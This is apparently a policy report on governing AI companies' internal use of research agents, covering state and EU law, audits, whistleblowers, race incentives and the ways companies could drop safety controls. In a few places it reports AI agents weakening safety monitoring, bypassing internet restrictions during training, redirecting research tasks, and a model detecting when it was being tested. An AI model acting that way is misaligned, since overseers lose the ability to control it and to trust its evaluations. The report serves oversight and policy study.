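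Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly, as a material contribution in a single incident to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The definition doesn't list faster capabilities research, so a company has to address it only where it makes one of those outcomes more likely.

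Every three months, the company sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the company specify another reasonable schedule, while New York's regulator must agree to one. The summaries are confidential. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this confidentiality among the late changes to SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

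Companies must also report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring might meet that definition, but an agent that swapped honesty questions for maths problems to do capabilities research almost certainly wouldn't.

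Neither law requires companies to keep transcripts, job records or a research-direction log. The closest requirement is that companies keep for five years any information they redact from published documents.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers models used only internally | Yes | Yes, if the company develops, deploys or operates them at least partly in New York | Disputed |
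| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Regular reports on internal use | Risk summary, normally every three months | Risk summary, normally every three months | No separate report; a general safety framework |
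| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York is already preparing to enforce its law. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened a registration portal and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The new office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. That wording seems broad enough to cover a compute split, so a New York regulation may be the quickest way to make one compulsory.

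According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the two state laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, and Trump's policy framework calls for overriding state laws that regulate AI development.

### Does the EU Act cover a model never placed on the market?

The EU AI Act regulates AI models and AI systems, which are models combined with the tools and software that let people use them. A research agent with access to code and a computing cluster is a system. The Act covers systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", but its scope clause mentions general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market.

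Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that the Act probably covers most models in internal use. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use", which describes a company that gives its staff an agent. The model inside the agent is also covered because, under Recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

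Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, considers other ways the Act could cover AI used inside a company. The Act also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. An American company whose engineers in Dublin use code written by an agent might therefore be covered even if the agent runs in Texas.

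The main argument against applying the Act to internal use rests on the Act's research exemptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. A company could argue that an unreleased model helping to build its successor is still at that stage. Kwon and Casper reply that the exemption covers only work done before any deployment, and that an agent already doing the company's daily work has been deployed.

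Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company specifically develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers systems such as models built for safety experiments, but not agents that speed up commercial development. If they are right, a company that trained an agent specifically for alignment research, and let it do nothing else, could have a better claim to the exemption than a company whose agents built products.

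Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Research agents that build the next commercial model seem essential to a product. A company has a stronger case for exempting an agent that only studies how to detect deception.

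Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers AI used inside a company. The case for coverage seems stronger for agents that staff in the EU use to build products than for a model that never leaves an American research team. The argument about models is also less secure than the argument about systems because it relies on a recital, which can guide a court's reading of the Act but can't override its articles.

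Even if the Act applies, regulators might learn little about internal use. The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, commits them to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. Pistillo points out that the code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of those risks, which neither state law does. But signatories must submit a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper write that before then, regulators mostly get the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

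The Act as adopted gave the Commission the power to fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

### What the reports can miss

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules for internal use. The first is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensively", so a company can decide for itself whether 50 researchers trying a new model for a week counts as extensive use.

Another gap is that a system can change substantially between summaries. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and equips with new tools in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it doesn't have to disclose any of them before the next summary. At the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, a whole generation of models can also fit between two summaries.

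The last gap is that regulators lack information. They receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither state law gives them a way to check whether a summary is accurate. New York's register will show which companies the law covers but not which models they use internally. A federal bill from 2025 would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on releasing a model, which wouldn't affect a company that used the model only internally.

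As one remedy, Kwon and Casper discuss basing the duties on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This targets the risk well but depends on the company's own account. They also discuss applying the duties once a model's total internal compute use passes a threshold. Auditors could check that much more easily, though compute is only a rough measure of danger.

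The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, addresses the timing gap in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should argue why that use is safe and can usually focus on the most capable or riskiest model. Details about insider threats would go mainly to regulators in confidence. One such report could serve California, New York and the EU code. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, long enough for an agent to finish many research projects.

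Compulsory audits, unlike better timing, might make the reports more accurate. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, will add independent audits of safety compliance from the start of 2027. In September California passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for outside assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A compliance audit would help with research tasks only if the company's framework had a rule about them.

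### The White House Accord

The Accord is one page long. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the executives who signed it with Trump. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
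- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The first layer could cover research agents, because it applies during training as well as deployment. But the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concerns how models behave, not what research they do, and it sets no share of compute for safety. An auditor could confirm that every control worked even if the company did no safety research beyond running those controls.

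The Accord has no legal force. NDTV Profit reports that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, so a company could count its existing agreements with evaluators toward its audit commitment. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. If Congress did so, the independent audit would be the most useful step for checking research tasks, provided the law let auditors see job records.

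### When a false statement creates liability

Suppose a company's safety framework promises that each new model will do only safety research for 14 days. On the third day, a manager has the newest model write training code for the next flagship model. The company has violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework, even if it never lied about doing so. If it then announces that it kept the promise, it has probably also violated the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The RAISE Act contains the same rules, and in both states the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

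A company can reduce this risk by keeping precise promises out of its framework. If Anthropic's promise of a 14-day wait appears only in Amodei's essay, breaking it wouldn't by itself violate SB 53. But falsely claiming to have kept it might count as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. A company can also drop a promise from its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

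The case is harder when a company misreports how much of its compute goes to safety research, because that figure isn't obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. A company that counted work on reward gaming as safety research could also say it did so in good faith, though that excuse wouldn't cover relabelling a flagship training run.

The state penalties are too small to do much to deter a large company. NDTV Profit puts OpenAI's annual revenue rate at nearly $70 billion, so OpenAI earns $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU maximum, 3% of revenue, would be about $2.1 billion. Kwon and Casper suggest fines scaled to revenue, a ban on outside releases until the company complies internally, or personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent how they use internal models.

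False statements in financial filings can cost far more than $1 million. When a company first sells shares to the public, US law lets buyers sue it over an untrue statement of a material fact in the registration documents. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later reports, investors generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Anthropic's October filing already includes statements about compute that investors could test. Gan reports that Anthropic said in the filing that demand has historically exceeded capacity, and warned that leased infrastructure might not suit its future needs.

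A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The difference between a 4 and a 6 percent safety share might not be material. A large hidden capabilities programme could be, especially if the law capped capabilities work, because getting caught could stop the company's research.

Calling the share an estimate wouldn't fully protect the company. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. A company that reported a rise in safety research without disclosing that it had loosened its definition could therefore be liable. But in *Macquarie* (2024), the court held that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over silence alone. A company therefore takes much less legal risk by publishing no compute split than by publishing a careful estimate, which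 is a good reason to make publication compulsory.

### How whistleblowers could expose one

Staff will know if a manager told them to relabel a project, though an auditor may never find out. SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone at the company able to investigate. If a court finds that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

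Large companies must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, except those in which they are accused.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They probably don't cover an engineer who schedules training runs and notices one falsely labeled as safety work. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a violation of SB 53. Contractors were removed from SB 53's protections before it passed, according to the California State Assembly. METR's team at Anthropic probably isn't covered either, because its members are employed by METR.

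The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees and some contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The EU AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower rules to reports of violations of the Act.

Staff would have a stronger incentive to report a false figure in a financial filing, because the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The Commission also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it.

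An employee would still need evidence. The original request for a project, its job records and the label the company later reported might be enough for an investigator to act on. But if the false safety share appeared only in a blog post, the employee might have no violation to report. A law requiring companies to publish an accurate split would make the false figure a violation.

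## Whether the controls would hold under commercial pressure

A company that has promised to keep its agents on safety research can break the promise in an afternoon. It doesn't need to hire or retrain anyone, because an agent that can study deception can also write training code. The company can immediately develop AI faster. This may make a catastrophe slightly more likely, but the catastrophe may never happen, and its harm would be shared by everyone.

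### When keeping a promise pays

Let *G* be what a company gains by breaking a rule, *p* the chance that someone catches it, and *F* the penalty, which includes lost customers and staff as well as fines. A company that cares only about money will comply if

*pF > G*

Suppose a law sets a safety floor, and a company with OpenAI's revenue could gain $200 million by passing off some capabilities research as safety work. An auditor who reads 30 projects might catch small-scale mislabelling 40 percent of the time. The penalty would then have to exceed $500 million to deter this. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be far too small, while the European maximum, about $2.1 billion for OpenAI, would be more than enough.

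The sum changes if the company suspects a rival of cheating. Let *q* be the company's estimate of the chance that the rival is cheating, and *L* the business it would lose by keeping the rule while the rival broke it. If cheating would avoid that loss, the condition becomes

*pF > G + qL*

With *q* at 50 percent and *L* at $2 billion, the penalty has to exceed $3 billion, so even the European maximum is too small. The dollar amounts are invented, but whatever the amounts, weak audits encourage cheating in two ways. A company expects to get away with it, and expects its rivals to get away with it too.

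An opinion piece in The New Indian Express describes a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute model of a two-player race with four possible outcomes. In one, "Trust", both players would rather pause but each fears the other will cheat. Companies in that position might gain more from an audit that covers everyone than from a larger fine, because the audit would lower *q* as well as raise *p*.

*L* will probably grow. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez points out that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor's agents could do all the work of AI research, they might make several months of progress in that time. An adequate penalty may therefore become too small within a year.

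Real companies also care about things other than money, and the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI say they fear a catastrophe. The companies' record is a better guide than the formula to how much that fear affects their decisions.

### Commitments that gave way

Gan records that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the alignment team never received anything near that amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it would integrate the work across its other research. The reorganisation doesn't explain the reported shortfall in compute, though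 it may have been sensible.

The wording of OpenAI's pledge made it easy to neglect. Without a yearly schedule, OpenAI could put off most of the spending until the fourth year and still claim to be on track. The pledge also covered only compute secured by 2023. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, the pledged compute would make up little more than 1 percent of it by 2027.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities there and without comparable safeguards. The rationale is that such a release could raise the risk worldwide and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its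 safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Rodriguez sums up the clause as permission to cut corners if someone else does, which leaves out those conditions. But for most of them, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. And a company that only has to be safer than the most careless developer could end up with weak safeguards.

The clause could also affect research agents, because AI self-improvement is one of the three areas the framework covers. At the "Critical" level, where AI can fully automate AI research, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A reckless rival could give OpenAI grounds to relax its requirements when controls on research agents matter most.

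In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to pause training, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told *TIME* that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

In effect, both companies decided that *qL* was too large to ignore. They may be right, but neither policy can now be relied on to make its company hold back if its competitors do not. Both companies at least published these changes, whereas outsiders learned about the unmet compute pledge from journalists and departing staff.

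### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless held back in 2026, at some cost. In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its framework required.

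OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as another reason for slowing down. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. When it moved jobs for Astra, its strongest model, to more secure systems, it prioritized safety and alignment work, temporarily giving safety researchers priority access to the model.

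A month later, an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested its systems further. It also permanently stopped training the model involved.

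OpenAI was willing to accept expensive delays. But it had selfish reasons to fix a system that let agents attack other companies, since another attack could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. An agent that does capabilities research on a manager's orders creates no such risk for the company. Commercial pressure returned once the pause was over. OpenAI released Astra even though, according to Rodriguez, the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and the testers had told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

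Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to areas such as alignment. This may matter more than the delay, because people who have changed teams are harder to move back than agents or chips. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

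Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay's median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities is two to three days, about 6 percent of the delay, but suspects that the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The modelled effect is so small because only pretraining stops. Anthropic's people and agents can still test algorithms, prepare data and improve existing models through further training. They may also be able to use chips that the delayed run would have occupied. When pretraining starts in January, it should therefore use better methods than it would have in November. Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research will make up part of the lost time. A six-week stop to all capabilities research would have a far larger effect.

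The same weakness affects a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would be good but less useful than other ways of slowing progress. Pachocki accepts that the limit doesn't account for advances outside pretraining.

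Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. A model released six weeks late might cost Anthropic sales next spring while barely changing when AI becomes dangerous.

Anthropic appears to have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. But Anthropic was using Mythos internally for at least part of that time, and holding back a release can cost a company sales without taking the model away from its researchers.

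### Who competes for the chips

Anthropic's share filing helps explain why compute for safety research is vulnerable. All the company's work uses the same pool of chips, which has historically been too small to meet demand. Gan calculates that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Capabilities teams already have a large claim on the rest, and sales staff could reasonably ask why customers are waiting.

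An example shows how tempting it could be to divert compute from safety research. Suppose research uses 60 percent of the compute pool and safety gets 6 percent of that (the share in Anthropic's July snapshot), or 3.6 percent of the whole pool. Giving that compute to paying customers would let managers serve them about 13 percent more and collect the revenue almost immediately. Giving it to capabilities research would speed up progress by only about 3 percent, as Gan's square-root rule implies.

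At present, a surge in customer demand may threaten safety research more than the race for better models does. The 70/25/5 split would change this, because moving five percentage points from safety to capabilities would double the compute for capabilities and speed up progress by about 41 percent, before counting any spillover. A company would gain far more by breaking the strict rule than it could by abandoning its safety research today.

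Anthropic also faces pressure from its new shareholders, who will want a return on the $81.3 billion raised in its 19 November listing. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned them in the filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The filing also disclosed the pretraining delay as a business risk, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure in his essay.

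Those warnings give managers some protection, because shareholders who bought after reading them have less reason to complain about a delay. But the warnings don't oblige managers to keep delaying. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors think of restraint.

### The race to the top

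Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, says it builds a technology it considers dangerous because, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the strategy as a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too.

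Recruitment is one way such controls could spread to competitors. thezvi quotes Amodei's account of asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. After a few candidates do so, Amodei says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

There is some evidence that companies follow a rival's example. OpenAI at least partly matched Anthropic's promise to give evaluators access, but no other leading company appears to have copied Anthropic's compute split. An example is most likely to spread when companies give up little by copying it. A company can admit a few evaluators without slowing down, but if it copies a rule that slows research, it loses the advantage it would have had over companies that follow the rule.

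thezvi objects that Anthropic is running two races at once. By racing to superintelligence, it encourages others to do the same, while the safety practices it hopes they will copy are, in thezvi's view, still woefully inadequate. thezvi also thinks a company could set a good example from second place.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, made a similar complaint in a statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to *The Next Web*, it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the pause commitments that Anthropic had dropped in February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they agree that Anthropic is inconsistent more than they agree on what it should do instead.

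Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with illustrative numbers. Suppose AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if another company does. Stopping alone would then make the outcome worse, even though a 20 percent chance of disaster is terrible. Anthropic could ask everyone to slow down and refuse to stop by itself without contradiction.

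The argument is coherent, but every other company can make it too. If each believes it is the safest, they all keep racing. Outsiders also can't check the 20-point difference the argument depends on. And the argument covers only two options, stopping and continuing at full speed. Anthropic could give safety research far more than 6 percent of its research compute and still stay near the frontier.

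Amodei accepts that setting a good example isn't enough. Anthropic is acting alone only on the first step of his September plan, which is to admit embedded evaluators. The second step, common limits on the rate of progress for companies in democratic countries, raises legal problems and would need government support. The third requires agreement between governments.

### How much of its lead the US would lose

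A limit on every American company would deal with the fear of domestic rivals but not with competition from China. ChinaTalk puts China's lag at six to seven months based on public release dates, but estimates that the true gap is about two months longer because American companies often keep their best models internal for months.

If American companies slowed down, China would probably slow down too. Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as well as techniques and training materials that American companies have already tested. Slower American progress would give them less to follow and, according to the AI Futures Project, less worth stealing. If American companies worked at half their normal pace for a year while China kept its pace, they would lose six months, which is most of their lead. Because China would probably slow down as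 well, the actual loss would probably be smaller.

ChinaTalk's case that the US would keep part of its lead rests largely on an estimate by IFP. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies close about half of that lead.

There is little evidence on distillation, and ChinaTalk's conclusion depends on how long a slowdown lasts. Lifland thinks the American lead is nowhere near long enough to allow the slowdown needed to make the risk very small.

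Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards against distillation have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow and leave more room to slow down. But Chinese developers would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

ChinaTalk also considers having companies wait longer to release new models. This would probably preserve the American lead better, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But it would not limit the companies' internal research agents, which could use the unreleased models to build the next ones.

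A government that is afraid of losing the AI race to China also may not want to punish its own companies for cheating. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to Amodei's September proposal by rejecting a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

### How a company could drop each control

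Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its pretraining delay had happened. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk, but outsiders can't use it to check the dates.

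Most of the controls on research agents have the same problem, as the table shows.

| Control | How a company could abandon it quietly | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Task whitelist | Interpret the permitted tasks more broadly, or approve more exceptions | Nothing, unless the company publishes the list and counts its exceptions |
| Research-direction log | Write vaguer entries, or stop reviewing them | Nothing, unless auditors read the log |
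| Model lag | Label more jobs as safety work, or decide that a new model doesn't advance the frontier | Very little, since release dates don't show who used a model internally |
| Compute report | Loosen the definition of safety research | A missing report, or a sudden change in the shares |
| Safety floor with publication | Publish work on obsolete models | Less useful research |
| External audit | Narrow the scope, or delay access to records | A missing or more limited report, if the evaluator is free to explain it |

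Whitelists and logs are the easiest controls to abandon, because a manager can weaken either without announcing it. A regular compute report is much harder to drop. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 to publish its alignment team's share of compute quarterly, the shortfall would probably have become obvious well before *Fortune* reported it. The company could still have hidden it by counting other work as alignment, so the report would need a fixed definition of alignment work. A company that changed the definition should have to recalculate its earlier figures and publish both versions.

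Public rules also make it harder for a company to give in to commercial pressure gradually. The company could publish the wording of its whitelist and the number of exceptions it grants each month without revealing any research. If exceptions rose from 20 to 200 just before a product launch, employees and journalists would know to ask why.

Embedded evaluators are best placed to notice if a company quietly loosens its definition of safety research or restricts access to its job records, but their contracts have to let them report it. METR can already disclose redactions, and a similar right to report these changes would not expose trade secrets.
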